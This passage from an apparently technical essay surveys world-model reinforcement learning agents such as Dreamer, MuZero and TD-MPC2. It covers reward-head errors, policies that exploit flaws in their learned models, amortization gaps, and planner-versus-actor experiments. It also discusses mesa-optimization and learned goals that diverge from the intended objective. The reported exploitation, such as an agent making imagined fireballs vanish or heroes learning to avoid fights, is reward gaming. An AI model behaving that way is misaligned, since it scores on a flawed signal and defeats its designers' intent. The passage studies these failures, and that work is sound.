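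Their explanation is about timing. Suppose a robot earns 1 point at the moment a block touches a bin, and the camera doesn't show exactly when that happens. A reward head that predicts the point one step late has a squared error of 1 for the step it missed and another 1 for the step it wrongly chose. If it predicts 0 throughout, its total error is only 1. It does better by ignoring the reward. (DreamerV3's reward head actually assigns probabilities to a set of possible values and doesn't minimize squared error, so the argument fits it only loosely, though that method also penalizes confident predictions at the wrong step.)

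The agents failed at steps whose rewards their reward heads had trouble predicting. In a task with several stages, the reward head didn't reliably detect the end of the second stage, and the agent got stuck after the first. In a simulated earthmoving task, the reward head missed the reward for dumping rocks into a truck, and the agent often dropped them outside. Someone who knew only the official reward would have expected both agents to do better. The reward heads' predictions would have explained much of the shortfall, which is an advantage of having an explicit reward head to inspect.

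Lee and colleagues spread each recorded reward over neighbouring steps before training. This improved reward prediction for 15 of the 19 Crafter achievements they could compare, and the agents did much better on three robotic tasks. But two of the three ways of spreading rewards made the agent worse at Crafter, probably because the reward head began to predict rewards that never came. Training the reward head on more sequences with rare rewards also helped, but less, so rarity was only part of the problem.

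Later designs include partial remedies. DreamerV3 trains the critic on real rewards, a change made after Lee and colleagues had tested an agent whose critic learned only through the reward head. Dreamer 4 draws half of its training sequences from recordings in which a player completes one of the tasks. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) treats the reward head as a separate source of error and bounds the loss of real return with two terms, one for errors in the dynamics and one for errors in reward. The dynamics term can grow when the predicted reward changes sharply between similar states. Sparse rewards change about as sharply as rewards can, so they may be hard to learn and may also make small errors in predicting the next state more harmful.

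LeCun's hard-wired intrinsic cost would avoid the problem of missing examples, because designers write it down instead of fitting it to data. But they could still write the wrong formula, and the cost would still be computed on states predicted by a learned model, whether in planning or in imagined trajectories.

### Reward that only the world model predicts

Model exploitation occurs when a policy earns a high score by taking advantage of errors in the world model. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber documented it in their 2018 paper *World Models*. Their agent had to dodge fireballs in a room from the video game Doom, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. The agent trained entirely inside a learned model of the game. In early experiments, it found ways of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of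 which works in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust how random the model's predictions were. At the lowest setting, the trained agent averaged 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, where an agent acting at random averaged 210. The agent was less ingenious than these numbers suggest, because at that setting the imagined monsters hardly ever fired, whatever it did. With more randomness, the tricks became unreliable, and the best agent averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game.

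Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained a policy inside a learned model of a much larger game, a battle between two teams of five heroes. The objective was explicit. It was the game's own reward with adjusted weights, including 100 points for a win, smaller amounts for destroying towers and killing opponents, and, at first, a penalty for dying. In two training runs, the policy repeatedly reached about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to eight or fewer after four to six more updates. During one of these collapses, reward in the model correlated only weakly with real wins (0.23). Real kills and deaths fell along with the wins because the heroes were learning not to fight. The model gave them too much experience for playing safely. Experience also earned reward, so this error and the penalty for dying together made avoiding fights look good.

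Nobody reading that reward formula would have expected a team that refuses to fight. The formula was explicit and the policy was learning to score well on it, but the world model predicted the consequences incorrectly. An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the error, because the model predicted about the right number of fallen towers on the games in its training data. On games played by the final policy, it predicted 1.79 times too many.

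Kieto stopped the collapses by removing the penalty for dying and penalizing the policy for moving away from the version that had done best in real games, with the same weight of 0.3 that Dreamer 4 gives its cloned policy. The loop also kept retraining the world model on the policy's newest games. The final policy won 70.2% of 600 real games, up from 33.7% before this loop began. (These figures are for one side of the map. No policy won from the other side, including the game's own.)

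This test was harsher than Dreamer's usual training. Kieto's imagined games ran for 1,400 steps. The first three Dreamers imagine about 15 steps before starting again from a recorded state, which leaves less time for errors to build up. Short horizons seem to help. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, and suggested the short horizon as one reason. But that agent also replanned at every step, and the comparison covered only one task with three training runs.

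Even a small average error doesn't rule out exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as the model rating one policy above another when the real environment would rank them the other way round, and proves that this can happen even when prediction error is low. Training can then favor the worse policy, even if the model rates it only slightly higher. To keep Dreamer 4's model from predicting success too often, its designers trained the video predictions only on ordinary recordings, leaving out the half of the data chosen for success.

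An actor that exploits its world model doesn't have a rival goal in any strong sense, since it does what its training scored highly. But it may behave as though it had one, and this behaviour can continue after the error that caused it is fixed. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a planner's model errors affect the action it is about to take, whereas errors in imagined training pass into the policy and the critic. Correcting the world model helps a planner at once, but a Dreamer actor that has learned to make imaginary fireballs vanish will make the same moves in front of real ones until someone retrains it.

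## Why a policy can match the objective in training and depart from it later

An actor can choose badly even when the world model and the reward head are both correct. Training adjusts one set of weights to score well on average over the states the agent practises in. That average can be high even if the actor chooses badly in rare states, and it does not constrain what the actor does in states that never came up.

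### The amortization gap

Suppose the agent is in latent state s, and let J(s, a₁, …, aₕ) be the total score that the world model, reward head and critic together give to a sequence of h actions. The amortization gap at that state is the score of the best sequence minus the score of the actor's:

gap(s) = max J(s, a₁, …, aₕ) − J(s, the actor's actions)

If the best sequence would score 10 points and the actor's scores 9.7, the gap is 0.3. Both scores come from the same objective and world model, so the gap doesn't measure errors in either.

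Dreamer's world model is partly random, and its actor sees each imagined state before it acts again. The actor can therefore beat a planner limited to a fixed sequence of actions, which can't react to what happens. From DreamerV2 on, the training objective also favours varied actions or, in Dreamer 4, resemblance to human play. An actor that does exactly what its training favoured will still show a gap if J counts only reward. Real planners also fall short of the maximum. Bansal and colleagues' trained controller reached its goals more often than the matched search planner in all four of their test environments.

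The term comes from research on variational autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct data such as images. For each image, an encoder outputs a probability distribution over the hidden descriptions that could have produced it. One could instead optimize that distribution separately for every image, but this is slow. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the encoder's total shortfall into two parts:

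log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q])

Here L[q] is the score of the encoder's distribution for image x, L[q*] is the best score for any distribution of the permitted shape, and log p(x) is the best score with no restriction on shape. The first bracket is the approximation gap, which comes from the restricted shape. The second is the amortization gap. To estimate it, Cremer and colleagues optimized a distribution for each image until the score stopped improving, instead of using the encoder's distribution.

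With the simplest shape, the approximation and amortization gaps were about equal on handwritten digits (1.43 and 1.34, in units of log-probability). They were 3.06 and 4.22 on pictures of clothing, and 14.75 and 37.47 on simplified colour photographs. As the images got harder, a larger share of the shortfall came from the amortization gap, which is the loss from using one network for all of them.

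Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* that many policy networks do the encoder's job, but map states to actions instead of images to hidden descriptions. The gaps they measured on simulated robots were small and had a negligible effect on final performance, but the agents had trained on these same tasks.

### Where the gap comes from

A network with too little capacity can't output the right action for every state. When Cremer and colleagues used a larger encoder on the clothing pictures, the amortization gap fell from 4.22 to 3.09. When they used an encoder with no hidden layers, the gap on the digits rose to 43.22.

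A network can also be large enough to represent the best answer but fail to learn it, because training stopped early or reached a point where no small change improves the network. How this happens depends on the training method. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) distinguishes training a network to match known solutions from training it directly on the objective. Distilling a planner uses the first method, and Dreamer uses the second.

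Suppose a planner steers a robot around a pillar, half the time on the left and half the time on the right. A policy that learns to match these actions by minimizing squared error will output their average and drive into the pillar. A policy trained on the objective can learn to pass on either side, but it improves by small changes to its current behavior, so it may settle on the longer route and never find the shorter one.

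The remaining source is states that were absent from training. Amos writes the objective-based method as minimizing an average cost:

average over x drawn from p(x) of f(ŷ(x); x)

where x is a situation, ŷ(x) is the network's answer, f is the cost of that answer, and p(x) is how often each situation occurs in training. For Dreamer, the situations are the recorded states from which imagination starts and the imagined states that follow. Any other state has a weight of zero, and the actor's answer there is a by-product of what it learned elsewhere. *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) gives the extra shortfall on new data its own name, the amortized inference generalization gap, and attributes it to encoders that overfit their training data.

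More capacity can make this last problem worse. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an encoder that is too flexible generalizes badly, and Cremer and colleagues found that their larger encoder overfitted. The larger encoder became much worse at interpreting held-out images than an encoder with a more flexible output distribution, though both systems modelled those images about equally well. By analogy, a bigger actor might follow the objective more closely in training and less closely outside it. The analogy is limited because Dreamer keeps imagining new trajectories, while an image encoder sees the same pictures repeatedly.

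### A corridor with ten rooms

A made-up example shows how little a good training score can reveal. A corridor has ten rooms, and the agent can see which one contains a coin. It enters one room and earns 1 point if the coin is there. The coin is in the last room in 990 of the 1,000 training levels and in a different room in the other ten.

A policy that always enters the last room scores 0.99 in training. If the designers then place the coin uniformly at random, the same policy scores 0.10. A planner with a correct world model and reward head scores 1.00 in both cases, because it imagines entering each of the ten rooms and goes to the one with a predicted reward of 1.

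The policy's amortization gap is 0 when the coin is in the last room and 1 when it is elsewhere. The coin is elsewhere in 1% of training levels and in 90% of levels with random placement, so the average gap rises from 0.01 to 0.90. The policy's weights haven't changed, but the levels it already got wrong have become more common.

Any of the three sources could produce this policy. A network too small to use the coin's position can't do better than always entering the last room.

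A larger network could learn to follow the coin and gain the last 0.01, but this might take a long time. DreamerV3's training reinforces only actions that the actor takes. Suppose the actor's network puts all its probability on the last room, so the actor picks other rooms only through the 1% of its choices that are uniformly random. When the coin is elsewhere, the actor picks the right room once in 1,000 attempts. Such levels make up 1% of the total, so about one attempt in 100,000 finds a coin outside the last room. Failed attempts don't do much to change the actor's choices either once the critic has learned to predict no reward in those levels, because the result is then no worse than predicted.

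If all 1,000 levels had the coin in the last room, neither a larger network nor longer training would give the actor any reason to prefer the coin. "Go to the coin" and "go to the last room" would both score 1.00, and the outcome would depend on which rule the network happened to learn more easily. (Researchers found a similar failure in a platform game called CoinRun.)

The planner's perfect score depends on its reward head. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues warned in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that training data do not fully determine a learned model of the objective in unfamiliar situations. Suppose this reward head has learned "last room" instead of "coin", so it predicts 1 for entering the last room and 0 for entering any other. If the recordings come from an agent that always enters the last room, those predictions are right 99%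 of the time. The planner then goes to the last room too and does no better than the policy.

| Agent | What the reward head has learned | Score in training | Score with the coin at random | Average amortization gap with the coin at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that always enters the last room | Coin | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Planner | Coin | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Policy that always enters the last room | Last room | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0 |
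| Planner | Last room | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0 |

A gap of zero therefore doesn't show that an agent has the right goal. The third policy has no gap because its reward head contains the same mistake. An outsider could find that mistake by showing the reward head a coin in room 3, and would then correctly predict that both agents with this reward head will ignore the coin. Inspection is harder for the policy in the first row, whose reward head passes every test even though the agent goes to the wrong room nine times out of ten.

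The first policy's mistake can be detected while the agent runs. Amos notes that one can often check the quality of a network's answer and fall back on a slower optimizer when it is poor. In the corridor, the check would show a gap of 1, and the planner would then choose the action. The same check would not catch the error caused by the wrong reward head.

Closing the gap can do harm if the objective is inaccurate. Marino and colleagues built a policy that repeatedly improves its proposed action using feedback from a learned value estimate. With the usual settings, the estimate became more inflated than it did with an ordinary policy network, because the new policy was better at finding actions whose value was overestimated. They had to penalize uncertain values more heavily to stabilize the estimate.

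The planner in the second row also has a correct world model, which is a generous assumption. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) tested planning with current world models after changes in features such as colour, shape, size and background. For most models, success dropped sharply even when the changes were mild. So a real planner might fail in a repainted corridor for reasons unrelated to its goal.

### Direct and amortized optimization

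The corridor policy and the planner illustrate a distinction that Beren Millidge drew in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture. A direct optimizer works out a response to each new situation as it arises, for instance by searching a tree of possible moves. An amortized optimizer has learned a function from situations to solutions, which it evaluates in each new situation. The direct optimizer pursues reward as it acts, whereas the amortized optimizer was updated using reward during training, and the finished policy generalizes from behaviour that earned reward in the past.

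Many systems combine direct and amortized optimization. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, uses learned networks to guide its search. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, another writer's summary of the original post, treats them as the ends of a spectrum. Marino and colleagues' policy would be somewhere in the middle, since it is a trained network that uses the objective while selecting actions. A trained Dreamer is close to the amortized end.

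Millidge gave several reasons why amortized agents may be safer. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can arrive at behaviour unlike anything it has done before. An amortized agent is limited by how far its network generalizes, so its behaviour should stay close to what it learned. Extra computation lets a direct optimizer search further, but it helps an amortized agent model its training data more accurately, which could improve safety if the data contain little dangerous behaviour. Millidge also expected the abilities of amortized agents to grow predictably, without sudden jumps from small amounts of data, and noted that designers can shape the data as well as the reward.

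These reasons fit a network trained on a fixed collection of good solutions better than they fit Dreamer. In the first three Dreamers, the actor has no such collection. It generates its own practice in imagination, and training reinforces whatever scores well, including behavior that exploits errors in the world model. A commenter on the Conjecture post raised this problem for reinforcement learning in general. With more computation, an agent can gather more experience, which may include the unwanted solutions that a direct optimizer would have found. Removing them from the data could be as hard as removing them from a search. Dreamer 4 is closer to what Millidge described, because its training penalizes the actor for moving away from a policy that imitates people.

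Another commenter objected that modelling a distribution isn't inherently benign, since almost any system can be described that way. The corridor example also suggests that staying close to past behaviour is safe only if that behaviour is harmless in the new situation. The policy that always enters the last room fails because it does just what it did before. Still, an agent that can only repeat and recombine what it has practised is less likely to invent a dangerous plan than one that can search for it, so the argument partly holds for the most extreme failures.

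### Whether the actor is model-free

Millidge's post mostly equates amortized methods with model-free ones and direct methods with model-based ones. Dreamer doesn't fit this pairing, because it learns with a model but acts without searching one. Whether to call its actor "model-free" depends on whether the word describes how the actor runs or how it learned.

At run time, a Dreamer-style actor has the form of a model-free policy. Amos calls such a network fully amortized, meaning it has no access to the objective when it selects an action.

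Dreamer's training is model-based by the usual definitions. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) requires a method to use a known or learned model and to learn a policy or value function that applies across states. Dreamer does both, but taken literally, this definition excludes PlaNet, which plans with a model but learns neither a policy nor a value function. Amos places methods on a spectrum from model-free to model-based according to how they estimate the value of an action, and the first Dreamer estimates this value from imagined trajectories.

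The first Dreamer's method for training the actor requires access to the world model's internals. DreamerV3 instead uses Reinforce, which would work just as well on trajectories from a real environment, so its actor is close to a model-free learner that trains in a simulated world. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes this use of a learned model as a simulator and notes that improving the policy needn't depend on the model's internal structure.

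The learned simulator does help in practice, because the agent can recompute its training signal. If engineers find that the corridor agent always goes to the last room, they can have the world model imagine many more levels with the coin elsewhere, score them with the reward head, and retrain the actor without new steps in the real corridor. They can also replace the reward head and retrain the critic and the actor on the new scores. An agent that learned only from real trials would need new ones, or would have to rely on records of the actions it already took. The repair works only if the world model predicts those levels correctly, which is uncertain when it has seen just ten of them.

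"Model-free" is a fair description of a finished actor when someone wants to inspect it, but the term is misleading when someone wants to correct the agent.

### When a policy might learn to search

Dreamer's designers removed the planner, but the actor could in principle learn to plan inside its own weights. In the standard treatment of this possibility, Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. PlaNet is an optimizer in this sense, but a bottle cap isn't, even though a designer optimized it to keep water in. An actor's high score doesn't settle whether it is an optimizer, because the definition depends on the computation inside the system.

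Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that is itself an optimizer a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it optimizes for its mesa-objective. Designers choose the training objective but not, directly, the mesa-objective, because training selects networks for their outputs and not for the objectives behind them. In one of their examples, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody could tell which until it reached a blue door.

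They suggested that building the search in by hand could help in two ways. The network would gain less from learning its own search, and designers could train the objective directly. Training corrects a component that predicts reward when its prediction is wrong, even if the prediction led to good behaviour, but it doesn't correct a policy for doing the right thing for the wrong reason. PlaNet has both advantages. Dreamer still trains a reward head, but its actor chooses actions without the search, so any benefit from searching at run time would have to come from something the actor learned.

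Hubinger and colleagues used a simple model to explain when training would favour learned search. An environment has N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. Training has a budget of P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the remaining options. It costs f(x) bits to build a network that can do x bits of searching for itself in any situation. The rest of the budget goes into tuning responses in advance, spread over all N situations. Training should then choose the x that maximizes

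(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose, for illustration, that P is 2,000 and f(x) is 10x². With 20 kinds of situation, the best x is 1, and each situation gets 99.5 bits of tuning and 1 bit of search. With 200, the best x is 10, and each gets 5 bits of tuning and 10 of search. Search becomes worthwhile when there are too many situations to prepare for separately. In the model, preparing for one situation doesn't help with another. That is rarely true of neural networks, so the model probably overstates the case for search.

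Several features of Dreamer count against learned search. Hubinger and colleagues expected it to be less likely when training uses far more computation than running the network, and when the network has little time to answer. The first Dreamer's actor is also a small network. A recurrent memory could help a network search over several steps, but in the first three versions the memory belongs to the world model, and the actor's training can't change it. Dreamer 4's policy head sits on a large transformer that has learned to imitate people, so it has more capacity for search.

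If a network must act too quickly to work out which actions lead to reward, training may favour simpler goals that usually coincide with reward, such as reaching the last room. Pressure to answer quickly may therefore discourage internal search and still make wrong goals more likely.

Millidge thought that a fixed number of layers and no recurrence would make powerful internal search difficult. A commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs and that feed-forward networks can compute a surprisingly wide range of functions. The question is partly empirical, and *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports evidence of planning inside one model-free agent.

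### What "implicit goal" can mean

The actor's weights might contain only habits, which in the corridor could be "keep walking" and "at the end wall, go through the door". Nothing in the network would represent the last room as a destination. The actor's implicit goal would be an observer's summary of what the actor tends to bring about. Hubinger and colleagues call this the behavioural objective, the goal that a perfect method for inferring goals from behaviour would recover.

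The actor might instead represent a goal. A pattern of activity in the network could stand for the room to reach, and later layers could steer towards that room. If an experimenter changed the pattern for room 10 to the one for room 3, the agent would go to room 3. "Implicit goal" would then refer to something inside the network, though no designer put it there or labelled it. The network could have such a goal without comparing plans.

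The actor might instead search by generating possible actions, predicting their results and choosing among them. Its implicit goal, called the mesa-objective, would be the standard it uses to compare them.

All three actors could score 0.99 in training and 0.10 with the coin placed at random, so we can't tell them apart by those scores. They might behave differently if someone blocked the corridor and opened a side passage. The actor with simple habits would probably walk into the barrier. The one with a represented target would keep heading for the last room but reach it only if it had learned to steer around obstacles. The one that searches could find the passage on its first attempt if it correctly predicted where the passage led. A rich enough set of habits could also include detours, so finding the passage wouldn't prove that the actor searches.

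One can argue that attributing goals to an actor that has only habits adds nothing. Hubinger and colleagues note that any object, even a brick, perfectly optimizes the objective "1 if it does what it in fact does, 0 otherwise", so saying that a brick has the goal of behaving like a brick is uninformative. By the same reasoning, "the agent wants to enter the last room" only repeats that it enters the last room, and an investigator would do better to list which features of the corridor trigger which actions.

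The argument works against goals inferred from behaviour after the fact, but it is weaker against a description that makes predictions. If the agent still reaches the last room from an unfamiliar starting point, with the doors repainted and the corridor twice as long, "it heads for the last room" has predicted more than a list of its old responses would have. If it gets lost, the description was wrong and the list was better. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is sufficient for coherent objectives, but they acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. An agent could therefore pursue the wrong room competently in many new corridors without searching or representing the room as a goal, and its designers would have the same reason to worry as if it did.

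## Experiments that compare the actor with a planner using the same world model

To find out what an actor loses by not planning, researchers can train one agent and test it twice, once with the actor choosing actions and once with a planner that uses the same world model, reward head and critic. Any consistent difference in score comes from how the agent chose its actions. Most published tests use agents other than Dreamer. They also score agents by the reward they actually earned, whereas the amortization gap compares choices by the agent's own predictions, and the two measures can give different results.

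### MuZero with and without its search

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) reports an early version of this test on MuZero. MuZero's actor suggests moves, a tree search tries out the promising ones in the learned model, and training adjusts the actor to match how often the search picked each move. This makes the actor a distilled planner, unlike Dreamer's. The eight tasks were the Atari games *Hero* and *Ms. Pacman*, a simplified Pac-Man with changing mazes, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board, and swinging up, running and standing with three different simulated bodies.

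MuZero uses search to supply the targets the actor learns to match, to pick moves while gathering training data, and to pick moves in the final test. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents that used search for only some of these purposes.

| Variant | Deep search supplies training targets | Search picks moves in training | Search picks moves in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | No | No | No | 46.7% |
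| Learn | Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| Data | No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

On this scale, an untrained agent scores 0% and the full MuZero scores 100%. Only the last two rows compare an actor with a planner, because those agents trained the same way. Removing search from the final test lowered the score by about 10 points, and removing it from training as well lowered it by more than 50. By the end of training, the networks' weights already held most of what search had contributed.

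Results varied widely around the median. The actor alone matched the full agent's score at *Hero* and reached 95% of it with the running cheetah, but only 56% at Go and 33% at swinging up a two-part pendulum. The agent won 72% of its games against a Go program of strong amateur level when it used search, and 40% when it didn't.

In a second comparison, which used fully trained agents on the seven tasks other than Go, search raised scores by 7.4 points. Increasing the search from the usual 10 to 50 simulated moves per decision to 625 lowered the median score by 4.7 points, possibly because errors in the learned model built up. Even when Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true simulator, extra search typically added only about 2 points.

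They also trained Pac-Man agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations and hurt beyond that. Searching with the true simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but those agents still scored far below agents trained directly on the new mazes. Poor generalization in the actor and critic also weakens a planner that relies on them. This complicates the idea that an agent could act from habit in familiar places and plan in unfamiliar ones.

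MuZero's search normally uses the actor's suggestions to decide which moves to examine. Hamrick and colleagues replaced it with breadth-first search, which examines every move without using the actor and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Performance fell sharply with any amount of this search. In Sokoban, where the agent has five possible actions, five simulations are enough to try each action once, but choosing the one with the highest estimated value worked much worse than following the actor.

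The collapse also happened with the true simulator, so wrong predictions of the next state can't explain it. Hamrick and colleagues blamed the critic, whose estimates are more likely to be badly wrong for actions the actor rarely takes. A search that keeps the highest estimate tends to find these errors, as Byrnes warned.

Someone who used this critic to infer which action the agent "prefers" would often be wrong about what the actor does, and the actor's choice would often be the better one. The amortization gap would also be misleading, because the actor's action scores below the best available one on the critic's estimates, yet the actor earns more real reward than the planner that follows those estimates.

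### How the actor's training changes the gap

*Dream-MPC* argues that amortized policies often generalize poorly, citing a 2022 paper by Arunkumar Byravan and colleagues on amortizing planners for continuous control. Its own results can't settle that, because the agents were tested on the tasks they trained for, but they do show how much an actor's performance depends on how it learned.

The tables cover two related agents, TD-MPC2 and BMPC. TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead and uses its critic to estimate the rewards after that. At each decision, its planner samples 512 action sequences, 24 of them from the actor, scores them, and shifts its sampling towards the best ones. It repeats this at least six times, which takes at least 9,216 world-model predictions. BMPC, a 2025 variant, plans in the same way but trains its actor differently. Each benchmark in the comparison has eight tasks,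 with three trained agents per task and ten test episodes per agent.

| Benchmark | TD-MPC2 with planner | TD-MPC2 actor alone | BMPC with planner | BMPC actor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control (average return) | 657 | 367 | 711 | 706 |
| HumanoidBench (average return) | 761 | 224 | 769 | 428 |
| Meta-World (success rate) | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.83 |

One HumanoidBench task, reaching for a point with the left hand, has much larger rewards than the others and dominates those averages. Without it, TD-MPC2 averages 150 with its planner and 34 with its actor alone, and BMPC averages 289 and 187.

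TD-MPC2's actor falls furthest behind its planner when the body is complicated. On a pendulum with one motor, the actor scored 551 and the planner 595. The actor scored only 298 against the planner's 933 at making a simulated dog with 38 controls walk, and 142 against 899 for a humanoid with 24. BMPC's actor nearly matched its planner on the dog (930 against 937) and slightly beat it on the humanoid (930 against 917).

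The likely reason is that the two actors are trained on different objectives. TD-MPC2 trains its actor to choose actions that the critic rates highly. The planner chooses the agent's actions throughout training, so the agent rarely experiences the results of letting the actor choose, and nothing forces the actor to perform well without the planner. BMPC trains its actor to match the planner's distribution over actions. Every ten updates, it also replans from a small sample of past situations, so the actor has fairly recent plans to imitate. The two agents also have different critics, so the comparison isn't a perfectly controlled test of the actor's training method.

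A planner that uses much less computation closed part of the gap between TD-MPC2's actor and its full planner. It takes five action sequences from the actor and adjusts each one once, in the direction that raises its predicted score, using 15 world-model predictions in total. On Meta-World, this raised the success rate from 0.38 to 0.62, close to the full planner's 0.67. The actor's proposals there apparently needed only small corrections, as one would expect if the actor was pursuing roughly the right outcome but imprecisely. On DeepMind Control, the same method closed less than a quarter of the gap.

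### Why the actor sometimes wins

On Meta-World, BMPC's actor had an average success rate of 0.83, compared with 0.58 for its own planner. These averages come from few agents. The success rate on each task is 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, as it would be if each of the three agents trained on that task either always succeeded or always failed. In that case, 20 of the 24 agents succeeded when using the actor and 14 when using the planner.

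If the difference is real, an unreliable critic could again be responsible. BMPC's actor always succeeded at pressing a button, while the light planner succeeded two thirds of the time and the full planner one third. Performance fell as the planner became freer to depart from the actor's suggestions.

One experiment in *Dream-MPC* tested this explanation by penalizing plans whose value was uncertain, measured by disagreement among the agent's critic networks. The penalty improved BMPC's planner from 0.58 to 0.67 on Meta-World, and from 489 to 778 at balancing on a board. But it lowered the planner's score at reaching from 4,125 to 2,279, and made TD-MPC2 worse on average on all three benchmarks. Critic errors therefore seem to be part of the explanation, but nobody has found a simple correction that works in every case. Imitation may also help the actor by averaging out some of the randomness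 in individual plans.

These planners partly depend on the actor. The actor proposes some of their candidate plans, and their critic estimates the return if the actor takes over at the end of a plan. The planner may therefore assign little value to a useful strategy that the actor would never propose or continue. As a result, the performance gap between the planner and the actor could understate how far the actor is from the best possible behaviour.

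### The missing test on Dreamer

*Dream-MPC* also adds its light planner to the first Dreamer. The combination scored 836 against ordinary Dreamer's 751 with the running cheetah, 298 against 182 with a hopping robot, 632 against 575 with a running walker, and 147 against 134 with the two-part pendulum. The agents with the planner had also used it during training, so these differences don't directly measure what Dreamer's actor loses by not planning.

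A planner that acts during training changes the recorded data from which the world model, reward head and critic learn. It also changes the actor, because imagination starts from recorded states. The higher scores could therefore come from better training, better choices during testing, or both. Hamrick and colleagues found that search contributed more to MuZero during training than during testing, which makes better training quite a plausible explanation.

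An earlier paper by Jyothir S V, Yann LeCun and others (2023) came closer to the right experiment by adding a planner to trained Dreamer models. According to *Dream-MPC*, it reported promising results on two tasks with sparse rewards but left out details needed to reproduce them. In the rerun reported in *Dream-MPC*, the planner looked only one step ahead and generally did worse than Dreamer's actor alone.

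A controlled experiment would compare the actor from one trained, frozen Dreamer with a planner using the same world model, starting both from the same states and keeping everything else the same. It wouldn't require new theory or much computation. Without it, we can only guess the size of the run-time gap in Dreamer from agents whose actors learned in other ways.

### When the planner gathers the data

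Letting the planner act during training causes another problem, which *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls policy mismatch. TD-MPC2's critic is supposed to estimate how much reward the actor would earn, but it is trained on recordings of the planner's actions. It therefore has to extrapolate to estimate the value of actions that the actor favors but the planner avoids. If those estimates are too high, the agent may never try the actions and collect the data that would correct them.

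Lin and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with the returns the actor earned. The critic overestimated returns by 15% on a simple hopping robot and by 231% on a trotting dog. On a humanoid with 61 controls, the error was 746% for crossing a series of slopes and 2,159% for running.

They illustrated the cause with a small network of states with two endpoints, one of which the critic overvalues. An agent that starts on the left and looks one step ahead always finds the route worth 10 points, so it never visits the overvalued endpoint and the critic's error remains. When the agent starts on the right, that error leads it the wrong way. An agent that followed the critic from the beginning would have gone to the overvalued endpoint, found it worth less than estimated, and corrected the estimate.

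Their repair changes what the actor learns to maximize:

Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) + β log μ(a|s)

Q is the critic's estimate for action a in state s, π(a|s) is the actor's probability of taking that action, and μ(a|s) is the planner's probability of taking it at the time of recording. The middle term rewards variety, and the last one discourages actions that the planner was unlikely to take. The change needs fewer than ten lines of code. It greatly reduced the overestimation and more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score on the HumanoidBench movement tasks. An actor trained only to copy the planner, not to seek high values, did almost as well in the two tasks where Lin and colleagues tried it.

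When *Dream-MPC* repeated the measurement on a dog-running task, the error was smaller and had turned into underestimation by the end of training, so overestimation isn't the whole explanation.

*Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) keeps Lin and colleagues' repair and adds three changes. The critic learns from several rewards in a row before its own estimate takes over, the planner lowers the score of plans whose endings the critics disagree about, and the actor copies the planner more strongly in episodes that went well. Average return improved on 8 of 13 HumanoidBench tasks and fell on 5. It rose from 98 to 387 on the hardest balancing task, with large differences between training runs, and fell from 852 to 658 on the running task. The changes also interacted in odd ways, and on a hurdles task the agent did better without the first change.

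Both repairs make the actor resemble the planner in recorded situations. An outsider could then use the planner's objective to predict the actor's behaviour in those situations more confidently, but neither repair guarantees that the actor will resemble the planner in new ones.

Dreamer mostly avoids this mismatch because its actor gathers its own data. If the critic overrates an action the actor tends to take, the agent will probably take it and record a worse result than predicted. The reverse mismatch could arise if engineers added a planner to a finished Dreamer. The critic would have learned from the actor's behaviour, real and imagined, but the planner would use it to evaluate actions the actor had avoided. MuZero's breadth-first search failed in this situation, so a planner added for safety would need its own tests before anyone trusted it over the actor.

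### Planners that miss the apparent goal

A planner can minimize its stated cost and still fail to do what the cost seems to require. Bansal and colleagues ran into this while developing LePlanner, their trained controller for robot tasks. The controller drafts a plan of five blocks of five actions each and revises it using the world model's predictions. An earlier training objective measured only how far the last predicted state was from the goal. Minimizing that distance literally means being at the goal five blocks from now, though a reader would naturally take it to mean going to the goal.

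When the agent replans after every block, its behaviour departs from its first plan, because each new plan moves the deadline back. Suppose the goal is one metre away and every plan spreads the trip evenly over five blocks. The agent carries out the first block, covers a fifth of the distance, and makes a new five-block plan for the remaining 80 centimetres. After ten blocks it is still about 11 centimetres away. If it had carried out its entire first plan, it would have arrived after five blocks. Bansal and colleagues call this horizon-reset procrastination.

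They could see the tendency in the controller's plans. When the goal was only one block away, the predicted distance still reached its minimum at the fifth block. They fixed it by changing the training cost to

distance at block q + λ × average distance after block q

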